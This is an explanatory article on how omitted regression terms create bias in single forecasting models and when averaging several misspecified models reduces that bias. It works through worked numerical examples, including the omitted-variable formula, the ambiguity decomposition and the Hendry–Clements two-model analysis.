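# Misspecification bias in pooled regression forecasts: how omitted terms affect the bias and variance of model averages

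## What do bias and variance mean for a pooled regression forecast?

A regression forecast predicts a number, such as next quarter's economic growth, from other known numbers. It goes wrong partly because the outcome contains chance and partly because past data give only rough estimates of the model's coefficients. Misspecification adds further error when the model leaves out something that affects the average outcome. Forecasters who distrust any single model often average the forecasts of several. This average is called a pooled forecast, combined forecast or model average, and it can be more accurate than the forecasts that went into it. How much pooling helps against misspecification depends on what the models leave out. Explaining this requires exact definitions of bias and variance.

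### The conditional mean and models that fall short of it

We can write the outcome as y = μ + e. Here μ is the conditional mean, the average outcome given all the relevant information available at the time of the forecast, and e is noise, which averages zero whatever that information is. For example, the effect of a factory strike on next month's output is part of μ if the strike has already begun when the forecast is made, but part of e if it breaks out unannounced afterward.

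No forecast has a smaller expected squared error than μ. For any other forecast f based on the same information, the expected squared error is the variance of e plus (μ − f)², which is zero only when f equals μ. *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) points out that combining μ with other forecasts could not improve it, so the success of combining in practice suggests that real forecasts are not conditional means. They may use only part of the information or the wrong function of it, their coefficients may be badly estimated, or the process behind the data may have changed.

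Forecasters cannot observe μ, so they approximate it. A linear regression multiplies each of its inputs, called regressors, by a coefficient and adds up the products. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared gaps between past outcomes and fitted values. Hansen (2008), in *Least-squares forecast averaging*, writes μ as a sum of possibly infinitely many terms, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + ⋯, but each model that a finite sample can support uses only the first few x's. The rest of the sum is the omitted term.

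A linear regression can represent curved relationships because, as Hansen (2007) points out in *Least Squares Model Averaging*, the x's may themselves be terms of a series expansion, such as the square or cube of a variable. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship is therefore the same kind of mistake as leaving out a variable.

A model is misspecified when no choice of coefficients on its regressors can reproduce μ. Leaving out a term therefore does not always cause misspecification. For example, a model with an intercept and the temperature in Celsius loses nothing by leaving out the temperature in Fahrenheit, because the right coefficients make up for it exactly.

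### The parts of the squared error

Fix one situation, meaning the values of all the relevant variables, and imagine repeating the whole exercise many times: a fresh sample of past data, a fresh set of estimated coefficients, a fresh outcome. The lecture notes of Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), *Modeling Basics*, split the expected squared error in that situation as follows:

expected squared error = variance of the noise + (μ − average forecast)² + variance of the forecast around its average

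The first term, the noise variance σ², is the same for every forecasting method. The middle term is the squared bias, which is the squared distance between μ and the forecast averaged over all possible samples. The last term is the estimation variance, which arises because a different sample would have produced different coefficients and so a different forecast. The cross terms are zero because the new noise is independent of the old sample and the forecast's deviations from its own average have mean zero.

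In the standard case, where the noise has the same variance everywhere, Hansen's algebra implies that a least-squares model with k coefficients and n observations has an estimation variance of σ²k/n, averaged over the situations in the sample. Each additional regressor therefore adds σ²/n to the variance, and is worth including only if it reduces the error from bias by at least as much. A larger sample makes this added variance smaller but does not, in general, reduce the bias of a model that lacks the regressors it needs.

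The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the expected squared error averaged over all situations, and it is the usual measure for comparing forecasts. In his 2008 simulations, Hansen subtracts the noise variance σ² before reporting the MSFE, because σ² is the same for all the methods and would obscure the differences between them. Below, the MSFE includes σ².

### A forecast that ignores a coin

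Suppose an outcome is 11 when a coin shows heads and 9 when it shows tails, with no noise. The coin's result is known before the forecast is made, but the model contains only a constant. With plenty of data, the model forecasts 10, so the forecast error (outcome minus forecast) is +1 for heads and −1 for tails.

The conditional bias is the expected forecast error in one situation, so here it is +1 under heads and −1 under tails. The average bias is the expected forecast error over all situations, which here is zero. The forecast still misses by 1 every time, so its MSFE is 1. Tibshirani and Wasserman's formula squares the bias in each situation before averaging, so the positive and negative biases do not cancel.

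We now add noise with a variance of 4 and estimate the model on 100 past observations, half of which had the coin land heads. A second model also includes the coin flip as a regressor.

| Model | Noise | Squared bias | Estimation variance | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 5.04 |
| Constant and coin | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 4.08 |

Ignoring the coin reduces estimation variance by 0.04 but adds 1 to the squared bias. With 10,000 observations, the smaller model's estimation variance would fall to 0.0004, but its squared bias would still be 1.

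A zero average bias is weak evidence that a model is well specified, since least squares produces it almost automatically. Hansen (2012), in the lectures *Advanced Time Series and Forecasting*, notes that the errors of the best linear approximation average zero if the model has an intercept, and are uncorrelated with every regressor in it. This holds no matter how much the model leaves out.

Whether a forecast counts as biased also depends on what one holds fixed. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, restates a theorem that, when probability distributions stay constant, the best forecast from partial information is unbiased given that information, though less accurate than a forecast from all the information. For someone who cannot see the coin, 10 is an unbiased forecast and the coin's effect looks like more noise, but someone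 who can see it knows each time whether the forecast is too high or too low.

Conditioning on all the variables, as Hendry and Clements do, is more revealing for pooling. In their analysis, two investigators fit different models of the same outcome, each leaving out the variables that the other includes. Given all the variables, each forecast has a bias, which comes from the part of the missing variables that the included ones cannot predict. That bias averages zero over all situations, so average bias alone cannot show whether the two forecasts' errors in a given situation offset or reinforce each other.

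### What a pooled forecast averages

A pooled forecast is a weighted sum of the forecasts f₁, f₂, …, f_M from M models. In most work the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the pooled forecast lies between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. The simplest choice is to give each forecast a weight of 1/M.

In an example from his lectures, Hansen forecast US output growth for the second quarter of 2012 with 13 autoregressions, models that predict a series from its own recent past. The models used from zero to twelve past quarters, and their forecasts ranged from 2.59 to 3.45 percent at an annual rate. The equally weighted average of these forecasts is 2.84 percent.

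When fixed weights sum to one, the pooled forecast's error is the weighted average of the individual errors, so its conditional bias is the weighted average of the individual conditional biases. If one model's forecast is too low by 1 on average in some situation and another's is too high by 0.4, their equally weighted average is too low by 0.3 on average.

Estimation variance does not average in this way. For two models with weights w and 1 − w it is

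w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂ + 2w(1 − w)C

where V₁ and V₂ are the two estimation variances and C is the covariance between the forecasts, a measure of how far they move together from one sample to the next. Models estimated on the same data usually share much of their sampling error, which limits what averaging can remove.

Pooling the two models in the table with equal weights illustrates both rules. An average of linear regressions is a linear forecast whose coefficients are the averages of the models' coefficients, with a zero wherever a model omits a regressor (Hansen 2008). The pooled forecast therefore gives the coin half its proper effect, and on average it is 10.5 under heads and 9.5 under tails. The conditional bias is plus or minus 0.5, so the squared bias is 0.25. The estimation variance is 0.05, a little below the midpoint of the two models' variances, 0.04 and 0.08. The MSFE is 4.30, much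 better than that of the model without the coin and worse than that of the model with it. This is expected when one model in the pool is correctly specified and the sample is large enough to estimate it well, so pooling is of more interest when none of the models is correctly specified.

The discussion above treats the weights as fixed, but weights estimated from past data vary from sample to sample, which adds variance to the combined forecast. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) finds that tighter restrictions on the weights typically lower the upper bound on the combined forecast's variance, because they limit how much the estimated weights can vary.

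The word "pooled" has a second use that can confuse readers from applied economics. In panel data, where the same variables are observed for many firms, countries or people over time, a pooled regression is one regression fitted to the stacked data from all units. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (Kutta, Schumann and Dette, 2025) compares forecasts from such a regression with forecasts from a separate regression for each unit. With N units and T periods, the estimation variance shrinks in proportion to 1/(NT) for the pooled regression and only 1/T for the separate ones, but the pooled regression is biased for units whose true coefficients differ from the rest. This method also trades bias against variance, but it merges data before estimation, whereas the subject here is averaging forecasts after estimation.

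The overlap between "forecast combination" and "model averaging" is less harmful. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, observe that many writers use the terms interchangeably, though the first also covers forecasts from experts and the second began as a way of handling uncertainty about which model to estimate.

### From two airline forecasts to models as approximations

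The idea that an average can be more accurate than its members is older than regression forecasting. Wang and colleagues begin their history with Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. The modern literature starts with *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting them by their past errors, and showed that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

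A forecaster with two forecasts usually tries to find the better one and discards the other. Bates and Granger thought this might be sensible for analysis but unwise for forecasting well, because the discarded forecast nearly always holds some useful independent information. It may draw on variables that the other ignores, or it may assume a different form for the relationship. In the terms used here, both are differences in the omitted term. They cautioned that when the forecasts differ in the assumed form, combining them need not improve on the better forecast.

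The theory of weights that grew from this work did not treat misspecification separately. According to Wang and colleagues, Bates and Granger chose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error for a pair of forecasts, and Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger sets in 1974, assuming that the individual forecasts were unbiased. Forecasts like the one that ignores the coin are unbiased on average, so their conditional biases were hidden in the error variances. Hendry and Clements made these biases explicit by asking what happens when every model in the pool is misspecified in its own way. The *Econometrics Journal* published the final version of their paper, *Pooling of forecasts*, in 2004.

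Hansen based a method on the same premise. His 2007 paper describes the goal of model averaging as reducing estimation variance while controlling omitted-variable bias, and proposes Mallows model averaging, which chooses weights by a penalised measure of fit. The proof that these weights do as well as possible in large samples requires that no finite model in the sequence has zero bias. In 2008 Hansen objected that Bayesian model averaging assumes one model on the list is true. He preferred "to think of models as approximations" to a truth more complex than any of them, and to judge a method by a stated target such as its MSFE. In later lectures he said that finding the true model is irrelevant to forecasting. For the same reason he warned against choosing regressors by significance tests, which show whether the data can rule out a zero coefficient, not which estimate forecasts better.

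*High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation* (2025) proves separate results for when all the candidate models are wrong and when some are correct. In this framework, even a wrong model has a definite target, its "pseudo-true" coefficients, which minimize the expected loss for its set of regressors. For least squares, these coefficients give the best linear approximation to μ, and the gap between that approximation and μ is the bias that remains however large the sample grows.

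## How does the form of the omitted term determine a single model's bias?

The bias that remains in a large sample depends on how the omitted term relates to the regressors in the model. One omitted term may leave the forecasts unbiased, while another of the same size biases them by several units in some situations.

One example can show the whole range. Let x be a standard normal variable (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1), and let

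y = 2x + q + noise

The forecaster regresses y on a constant and x and leaves out q. We compare five versions of q:

- the constant 1
- x itself
- a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that is independent of x
- the curve (x² − 1)/√2
- a straight trend that climbs from −√3 to √3 over the sample, while x has no trend

In all five, q² averages 1, so the omitted terms are equally large by the measure that matters for squared error.

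### The omitted-variable formula

Take the general case first. Suppose y = β₁w + β₂z + e, where e is noise uncorrelated with w and z, and the forecaster regresses y on a constant and w alone. In a large sample, the least-squares slope tends to cov(w, y)/var(w), the covariance of regressor and outcome divided by the variance of the regressor. Substituting the equation for y into the covariance gives β₁var(w) + β₂cov(w, z), and dividing by var(w) gives the omitted-variable formula:

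slope on w → β₁ + β₂ · cov(w, z)/var(w)

Stoker (1983), in *Omitted Variable Bias and Cross Section Regression*, credits Theil (1957), in *Specification errors and the estimation of economic relationships*, with developing and popularizing the omitted variable bias formula. The ratio cov(w, z)/var(w) is the slope from regressing the omitted variable z on the included variable w. The bias in the coefficient on w is therefore the effect of z multiplied by how much z tends to change when w rises by one unit.

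Stoker gives the example of household food spending, which rises with both income and family size. A regression on income alone overstates the effect of income if richer families tend to be larger, and understates it if they tend to be smaller. The formula is also useful when nobody has measured the omitted variable. If gambling reduces food spending but has little correlation with income, leaving it out barely changes the income coefficient.

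In the running example, the formula gives a slope of 3 when q = x, because x then has two effects that the regression cannot separate. The slope stays at 2 for the other four versions. This includes the curve, even though x completely determines its value, because the curve is symmetric around zero. It is as high at x = −2 as at x = 2, so its covariance with x is zero.

q = x is the only omitted term that harms the slope estimate, but it is one of the two that do not harm the forecasts.

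### The part the model absorbs and the remainder

To see why, split the omitted variable into the part that w predicts and the part that it does not:

z = a + dw + r, where d = cov(w, z)/var(w)

The remainder r has mean zero and is uncorrelated with w. Putting this back into the equation for y gives

y = β₂a + (β₁ + β₂d)w + β₂r + e

Least squares converges to the line formed by the first two terms. The intercept absorbs β₂a and the slope absorbs β₂d, but no intercept or slope can account for any of β₂r, which is the conditional bias. It adds β₂²var(r) to the MSFE as long as new situations resemble those in the sample.

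| Omitted term q | Line in a large sample | Conditional bias | Added to the MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 2x | 0 | 0 |
| x | 3x | 0 | 0 |
| Independent of x, mean 0, variance 1 | 2x | q | 1 |
| (x² − 1)/√2 | 2x | −0.71 at x = 0, 5.66 at x = 3 | 1 |
| Trend from −√3 to √3 | 2x | about 1.73 next period | about 3 next period |
| 1, in a model without an intercept | 2x | 1 | 1 |

The model fully absorbs the constant and the copy of x, so by the definition used here it is not misspecified in either case. It absorbs none of the independent variable, the curve or the trend, so the full effect of each becomes bias, in a different form each time. With the independent variable, the forecasts are too high or too low in a way that cannot be predicted from x. With the curve, the bias is small and negative for ordinary values of x and grows quickly for extreme ones. Situations where x is above 2 or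 below −2 make up under 5 percent of the total but contribute about 59 percent of the mean squared bias.

The trend is the only one of the five forms for which the sample average understates the bias in the next forecast. Over the sample, the trend averages zero and its square averages 1. In the next period, just past the end of the sample, q is slightly above √3, so the squared bias is about 3. If the trend continues, the squared bias keeps growing for forecasts further ahead.

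The last row of the table drops the intercept, so least squares can only fit a line through the origin. The slope of that line tends to the average of xy divided by the average of x². Since x averages zero, the omitted constant does not affect the slope, and every forecast is too low by 1. If x had a mean of 1 instead (still with variance 1), the slope would absorb part of the constant and rise to 2.5. The bias would then be 1 − x/2, which is positive when x is below 2 and negative above it, and the mean squared bias would be 0.5.

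Dufour (2002), in *Specification errors in linear regression models*, shows that an intercept absorbs any non-zero mean the errors share, and concludes that omitting the intercept is usually a bad idea. If the model has an intercept, the mean of an omitted variable does not bias the forecasts as long as that mean does not change.

### The bias as a projection

With more than one regressor, it is easier to treat the whole sample at once. Let μ now stand for the list of conditional means at the n observations, and put the included regressors in the columns of a matrix X. The fitted values from least squares are Py, where

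P = X(X′X)⁻¹X′

The matrix P projects onto the included regressors, which means that it turns any list of n numbers into the closest one that a linear combination of those regressors can produce. Since the noise averages zero, the fitted values are Pμ on average, and the bias is

μ − Pμ = (I − P)μ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. McAlinn and Takanashi (2019), in *Mean-shift least squares model averaging*, write μ as the contribution of the included regressors plus an omitted term b. The projection reproduces the included contribution exactly, so (I − P)μ = (I − P)b. The true coefficients of the included regressors thus have no influence on the bias. If the example had 200x in place of 2x, the last two columns of the table would be the same.

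Dufour's algebra shows that unbiased coefficients and unbiased forecasts require different conditions. The coefficients on the included regressors are unbiased if the omitted variable is orthogonal to all of them, which in a model with an intercept means that it averages zero and is uncorrelated with the other regressors. The fitted values are unbiased only if the omitted variable is an exact linear combination of the included regressors or has no effect. An omitted variable orthogonal to the regressors therefore biases the forecasts by its whole effect without biasing the coefficients. If the omitted variable instead duplicates a regressor, that regressor's coefficient is biased because it absorbs the whole omitted effect, but the forecasts remain unbiased.

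Adding a regressor can make a coefficient more biased while making the forecast less biased. The textbook chapter *Conditional Expectation and Projection* compares a regression that omits two variables with one that omits only one of them, and finds no general rule about which has the less biased coefficient. For example, let w, a and b be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, let z₁ = w + a and z₂ = w + b, and let μ = w + z₁ − z₂. A regression on w alone gives w its correct coefficient of 1, because the effects of the two omitted variables on the slope cancel. When z₁ is added, the effect of omitting z₂ is no longer offset, and the coefficient on w falls to 0. But the mean squared bias of the forecast drops from 2 to 1. In a large sample from a stable population, adding a regressor can never raise the mean squared bias, because the larger model can reproduce the smaller one by giving the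 new regressor a coefficient of zero.

Dufour shows that the bias also makes the usual estimate of the noise variance too high. The average excess is the sum of the squared elements of (I − P)μ, divided by the difference between n and the number of coefficients. If the noise in the running example has a variance of 4, the estimate comes out near 5 whether the omitted term is the independent variable, the curve or the trend. A forecaster who looks only at the overall fit therefore cannot distinguish these omissions from one another or from noisier data. Plotting the residuals against x would reveal the curve, and plotting them against time would reveal the trend, but the forecaster cannot detect the independent variable without collecting data on it.

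Residual plots have limits too. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) cites results by Enno Mammen implying that the residuals of models with many regressors tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors look like.

### Why a biased coefficient can forecast well

The course notes *The CEF and Best Linear Predictor* simulate economic growth that depends on democracy with a coefficient of 0.5 and on institutional quality with a coefficient of 2. Institutional quality equals 0.6 times democracy plus an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.8. The omitted-variable formula gives a slope of 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.7 for a regression of growth on democracy alone, and the estimated slope in the simulated sample of 1,000 is 1.66.

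The coefficient of 1.7 is more than three times democracy's true effect of 0.5, but it gives better forecasts when institutions cannot be observed. A forecaster who uses 1.7 has a mean squared bias of 2² × 0.64 = 2.56, all of it from the part of institutions that is independent of democracy. A forecaster who uses 0.5 and ignores institutions has a mean squared bias of 4. The bias in the coefficient reflects information about institutions that the democracy variable carries, and correcting it would lose that information.

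This works only while democracy and institutions keep moving together as they did in the sample. Griliches (1977), in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, relied on the same condition when he looked back at his estimates of schooling's contribution to economic growth. He argued that omitted variables would not harm those estimates if they were uncorrelated with schooling or if their relationship with schooling persisted into the forecast period. Stoker states a version for national averages, in which a forecast of average food spending can leave out average family size if the distribution of family sizes at each income level stays constant over time.

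Griliches's wage regressions show that omitting a relevant variable may barely worsen forecasts. For 1,362 young American men in 1969, he regressed the logarithm of hourly wages on years of schooling and age. The schooling coefficient was 0.022, or about 2.2 percent more pay per year of school. Adding IQ scores reduced it to 0.014, so more than a third of the original coefficient had come from leaving out IQ. The coefficient on IQ was 0.0023, so by the omitted-variable formula the difference of 0.008 corresponds to about 3.5 more IQ points for each additional year of schooling among men of the same age. Yet the standard error of the residuals fell only from 0.337 to 0.336, so the two regressions are almost equally good at predicting the wage of another man from the same population.

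The regression without IQ can mislead on questions about policy. Suppose that the regression with IQ describes the causes of wages correctly. A law that kept everyone in school for another year, without changing their IQ, would raise wages by about 1.4 percent, not 2.2. The shorter regression was useful because an extra year of schooling came with 3.5 more IQ points, but the law would add the schooling without those points. Griliches did not accept the regression with IQ as final. Once he allowed for errors in the measurement of schooling and for its correlation with other influences on wages, the upward bias disappeared and possibly reversed.

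### Curved omissions and the range of the data

An omitted curve differs from an omitted variable because the part that the model absorbs depends on which values of x are in the sample. The theory goes back to White (1980), *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*. According to *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014), White proved that least-squares estimates converge to the coefficients of the best linear approximation in the population, and that in large samples they are approximately normally distributed around those coefficients. He also showed how to estimate their standard errors in a way that remains valid when the true relationship is not linear.

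"Best" here means closest on average, with each value of x weighted by how often it occurs. A different distribution of x can therefore produce a different line through the same curve. Buja and colleagues show that this happens if and only if the conditional mean is nonlinear. They point out that two studies of the same relationship may report different slopes merely because their data cover different ranges. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a regression coefficient as well specified if it stays the same for every acceptable distribution of the regressors. A forecaster can apply this idea by fitting the model separately to low and high values of x and comparing the slopes.

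In the running example with the curve, the fitted slope is 2 when x averages zero. If x averaged 1 with the same variance, the slope would be 3.41. The slope changes because, by Stoker's algebra, when x is normally distributed and the conditional mean is quadratic, the fitted slope equals the slope of the curve at the average value of x.

Cui, Ghanem and Kuffner (2018), *On Model Selection Criteria for Climate Change Impact Studies*, show in a simulation how large the effect can be. Using temperature records from US counties, they generated outcomes from the curve 0.2W − 0.05W², where W is the annual mean temperature, and then fitted a straight line in W. The average slope over 500 repetitions was −5.26, although the true coefficient on W is positive. The curve has that slope at a temperature of about 55, which is a plausible annual average for a US county if W is in degrees Fahrenheit. The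 line is a reasonable guide near that temperature but not for much colder or hotter places.

The bias that remains after the fit depends heavily on the spread of x. Buja and colleagues observe that a linear model is more likely to appear well specified over a narrow range of x, because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For the curve in the running example, halving the standard deviation of x divides the mean squared bias by 16. A model that passes every check on a sample with a narrow range may be badly wrong when the next value of x falls outside that range.

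The line can also fail across the middle of the data. In *Conditional Expectation and Projection*, a linear regression of log wages on years of work experience, among white men with 12 years of education, predicts wages that are too high for the youngest and oldest workers and too low for everyone else. Adding the square of experience improves the fit a lot. In this case the forecaster can remove most of the bias without new data, because the omitted term is a function of a variable already in the model.

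Curvature also makes the estimates less precise. Buja and colleagues prove that when the true relationship is curved and the values of x are random, the fitted line varies from sample to sample even without noise, because each sample covers a slightly different stretch of the curve. In the running example, with a noise variance of 4 and 100 observations, their formula gives a slope variance of about 0.04 if the model is correct, 0.05 if it omits the independent variable and 0.09 if it omits the curve. Omitting the curve adds more variance because the resulting bias is largest at extreme values of x, which also have the most influence on the slope.

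### Many small omissions or a few large ones

Suppose the independent variable in the example is the sum of ten independent effects, each with a mean square of 0.1, rather than a single effect. The mean squares add up to 1, so the MSFE is the same as before, but the bias is distributed differently. If a single effect takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, every forecast is off by exactly 1. If each of the ten small effects is +0.32 or −0.32 with equal probability, they partly cancel, and the bias is below 1 in about 66 percent of situations and above 2 in about 2 percent. A single effect that is zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise +10 or −10 also has a mean square of 1. A model that omits it shows no bias until the rare event happens, when the forecast is off by 10.

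Small effects are also harder to detect. With a noise variance of 4 and 100 observations of all the variables, the estimate of the single large effect would be about 5 times its standard error, well above the usual threshold of 2 for statistical significance. The ratio would average about 1.6 for each of the ten small effects, and a test would miss each one roughly two times in three. Different forecasters could then easily include different subsets of the ten in their models, which matters when they pool their forecasts.

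The cancellation depends on the effects being unrelated to one another. If every pair of the ten effects had a correlation of 0.3, their total would have a mean square of 3.7 rather than 1. Correlation with the included regressor also accumulates. Suppose each small variable has a correlation of 0.3 with x and, apart from that link, is independent of the others. By the omitted-variable formula, leaving out any one of them raises the slope on x by 0.09, which a forecaster might reasonably ignore. Leaving out all ten raises it from 2 to 2.95. This shift does not harm the forecasts as long as the correlations last, and the part of the omitted total that x does not capture has a mean square of 0.91.

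McAlinn and Takanashi adopt Hansen's infinite series of effects. If only three effects are nonzero, a model with the right three regressors has no bias. If the effects never reach zero, the bias depends on how quickly they shrink. For example, if the regressors are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the j-th has a squared coefficient of 1/j², a model with the first 10 regressors has a mean squared bias of 0.095, and one with the first 20 has 0.049. Each further halving of the mean squared bias requires about twice as many regressors, and the forecaster must estimate all their coefficients from the same sample.

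## When does averaging several misspecified models reduce bias?

Models that omit different parts of the conditional mean make different errors, and averaging their forecasts may cancel some of them. The conditional bias of the pooled forecast is the weighted average of the models' conditional biases. The MSFE includes the square of this bias, which is usually smaller than the weighted average of the models' squared biases.

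### The square of an averaged bias

Let b₁, …, b_M be the conditional biases of M models in one situation, let the weights w₁, …, w_M be non-negative and sum to one, and let b̄ be the weighted average of the biases. Then

b̄² = Σ w_m b_m² − Σ w_m (b_m − b̄)²

The last term cannot be negative, so the squared bias of the average never exceeds the average squared bias. The two are equal only if all the models with positive weight have the same bias.

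This guarantee is relative to a typical member of the pool, so the pooled forecast can still be more biased than the best member. Suppose one model's forecast is too low by 1 on average and another's is too low by 0.4. Their equally weighted average is too low by 0.7, and its squared bias of 0.49 is less than the models' average squared bias of 0.58 but about three times the better model's 0.16. If the second forecast is instead too high by 0.4, the average is too low by only 0.3, and its squared bias of 0.09 is smaller than either model's. In a single situation, an equal average of two forecasts has less bias than the better one only if the two biases have opposite signs and the larger is less than three times the smaller.

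Over many situations the requirement is looser. Write B₁ for the mean squared bias of the worse model, B₂ for that of the better one, and C for the average product of the two biases. The equal average has a mean squared bias of (B₁ + B₂ + 2C)/4, which is below B₂ whenever

B₁ + 2C < 3B₂

If the two biases are unrelated, C is zero, and the average beats the better model as long as the worse model's mean squared bias is less than three times the better model's. In many situations the biases still have the same sign, and the better forecast would have been the safer choice, but the gain from cancellation in other situations outweighs this loss.

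Adding more models reduces bias only up to a point. If M models all have mean squared bias B and every pair of biases has correlation c, the mean squared bias of their equal average is B[1/M + (1 − 1/M)c]. If the biases are uncorrelated, averaging ten models leaves 10 percent of the mean squared bias. If the correlation is 0.5, ten models leave 55 percent and a hundred leave 50.5 percent. Adding more models cannot reduce the mean squared bias below cB, which comes from bias the models share and requires a different remedy.

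### Disagreement and accuracy

The same algebra works for the forecast errors themselves, with no need to know μ. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for averages of neural networks, which are flexible regression models, but it applies to any set of forecasts. If f̄ is the weighted average of forecasts f₁, …, f_M and y is the outcome,

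(y − f̄)² = Σ w_m (y − f_m)² − Σ w_m (f_m − f̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the average squared distance of the forecasts from their average. The proof in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) starts by writing each error y − f_m as (y − f̄) − (f_m − f̄). Squaring this and averaging over the models gives the two squared terms and a cross term, −2(y − f̄) Σ w_m (f_m − f̄). The sum in the cross term is zero because the weights sum to one.

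For example, suppose the forecasts are 8 and 11 and the outcome is 10. The squared errors are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. Each forecast lies 1.5 from their average of 9.5, so the spread is 2.25. The difference, 0.25, is the squared error of the average forecast. Now suppose the forecasts are 7 and 8. The squared errors average 6.5, but the spread is only 0.25, so the average forecast has a squared error of 6.25. This is barely lower than the 6.5 and much higher than the better forecast's squared error of 4.

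The forecaster can compute the spread before the outcome is known. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the spread is a lower bound on the average squared error of the individual forecasts, since the left side of the identity cannot be negative. If the forecasts disagree widely, some of them must therefore be bad. Forecasts that agree closely can also be bad, because models that omit the same terms make similar errors. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that strongly biased networks tend to agree for this reason, and that averaging them reduces the error very little.

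More disagreement among forecasts helps only if the individual forecasts do not become worse as a result. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 points from a square wave and tried to make them differ by withholding a different 40 points from each. The average was about as accurate as an average of networks trained on all 200 points, so the extra disagreement only made up for the loss of data. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, argue on similar grounds for trading disagreement off against bias and variance rather than maximising it.

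They also use the identity to show that, apart from noise, the expected squared error of an average is the models' average squared bias, plus their average estimation variance, minus the expected spread of their forecasts. Forecasts spread out because the models have different biases and because their estimated coefficients contain different sampling errors. The spread from different biases reduces the bias of the average, and the spread from sampling errors reduces its variance.

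In its exact form, the identity requires squared error and an arithmetic mean. Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work, although it fails, even under squared error, when the forecasts are combined in another way, such as by taking their median. It holds for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events scored by squared error, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it to interpret why some models are harder to replace in a forecasting team.

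### Two models that each omit the other's variable

Whether two models' biases offset each other depends on how the variables they leave out relate to the ones they include. Hendry and Clements work this out for the simplest interesting case. The outcome is

y = β₁w + β₂z + e

where w and z average zero and their variances and correlation never change. One investigator regresses y on w alone and the other regresses y on z alone. Hendry and Clements ignore estimation variance, so whatever averaging gains here comes from bias.

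The w-model's conditional bias is β₂ times the part of z that w cannot predict. If r is the correlation between w and z, that part has variance (1 − r²)var(z). Similarly, the z-model's conditional bias is β₁ times the part of w that z cannot predict, which has variance (1 − r²)var(w). Hendry and Clements show that the covariance between these two unpredicted parts is

−(1 − r²)cov(w, z)

so their correlation is exactly −r. If w and z tend to move together, the part of z that w misses and the part of w that z misses tend to move in opposite directions.

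Now let β₁ = β₂ = 1, let the standard deviations be 1.5 for w and 1 for z, and let the noise variance be 0.16. With r = 0.75, 1 − r² is 0.4375. The w-model therefore has a mean squared bias of 0.4375 and an MSFE of 0.60. The z-model leaves out the more variable regressor, so its mean squared bias is 2.25 × 0.4375 = 0.984 and its MSFE is 1.14. Since cov(w, z) is 1.125, the average product of the two biases is −1.125 × 0.4375 = −0.492. The equal average has a mean squared bias of

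(0.4375 + 0.984 − 2 × 0.492)/4 = 0.109

and an MSFE of 0.27, less than half that of the better model.

| Correlation of w and z | w-model | z-model | Equal average | One regression on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1.16 | 2.41 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| −0.75 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

Changing the correlation to −0.75 does not affect either model's accuracy, because their errors depend on the correlation only through r². But the average product of the biases changes from negative to +0.492, and the MSFE of the average forecast rises to 0.76. The average forecast is now less accurate than the w-model but still more accurate than the z-model.

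The omitted-variable formula explains the difference. With r = 0.75, the slope on w tends to 1.5 and the slope on z tends to 2.125, because each slope includes part of the omitted variable's effect. Averaging the forecasts halves both slopes, which gives 0.75w + 1.06z, close to the true w + z. With r = −0.75, the same effect lowers the slopes, which tend to 0.5 on w and −0.125 on z, so the slope on z has the wrong sign. Halving these gives 0.25w − 0.06z, which is far from w + z.

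Suppose w = 0 and z = 1, so that μ = 1. With the positive correlation, the w-model forecasts 0, since an average w usually comes with an average z. The z-model forecasts 2.125, since a high z usually comes with a high w. The errors of −1 and +1.125 nearly cancel, so the average forecast is too high by only 0.06. With the negative correlation, the w-model still forecasts 0, but the z-model forecasts −0.125, since a high z now usually comes with a low w. Both forecasts are too low by about 1, and so is their average.

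The two models' squared biases average 0.711 whether r is 0.75 or −0.75. Subtracting the mean spread of the forecasts gives the squared bias of the averaged forecast, which is 0.711 − 0.602 = 0.109 when r = 0.75 and 0.711 − 0.109 = 0.602 when r = −0.75.

Whether a correlation favours averaging depends on the sign of β₁β₂r, not on the sign of the correlation alone. If z reduced y instead of raising it, a correlation of −0.75 would be favourable. Hendry and Clements say that averaging is more likely to beat the better model when the two effects have the same sign and the covariance is positive. Such variables reinforce each other, as when two indicators both rise in a boom and both signal higher growth. Averaging is less favourable when the variables' effects usually offset each other. Each variable then looks weak on its own, and the error is large when both happen to push y in the same direction.

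Hendry and Clements also derive how unequal the models can be. With both effects equal to 1, let s be the standard deviation of w divided by that of z, and suppose s is at least 1. The average beats the better model if

s² − 2rs − 3 < 0

When r is zero, the average beats the w-model only if s is below 1.73, the square root of 3. This limit rises toward 3 as r approaches 1 and falls toward 1 as r approaches −1. In the example s is 1.5, so the average beats the w-model whenever r is above −0.25. If the two regressors are equally variable, the average beats the w-model at any correlation above −1, but the gain is small when r is strongly negative.

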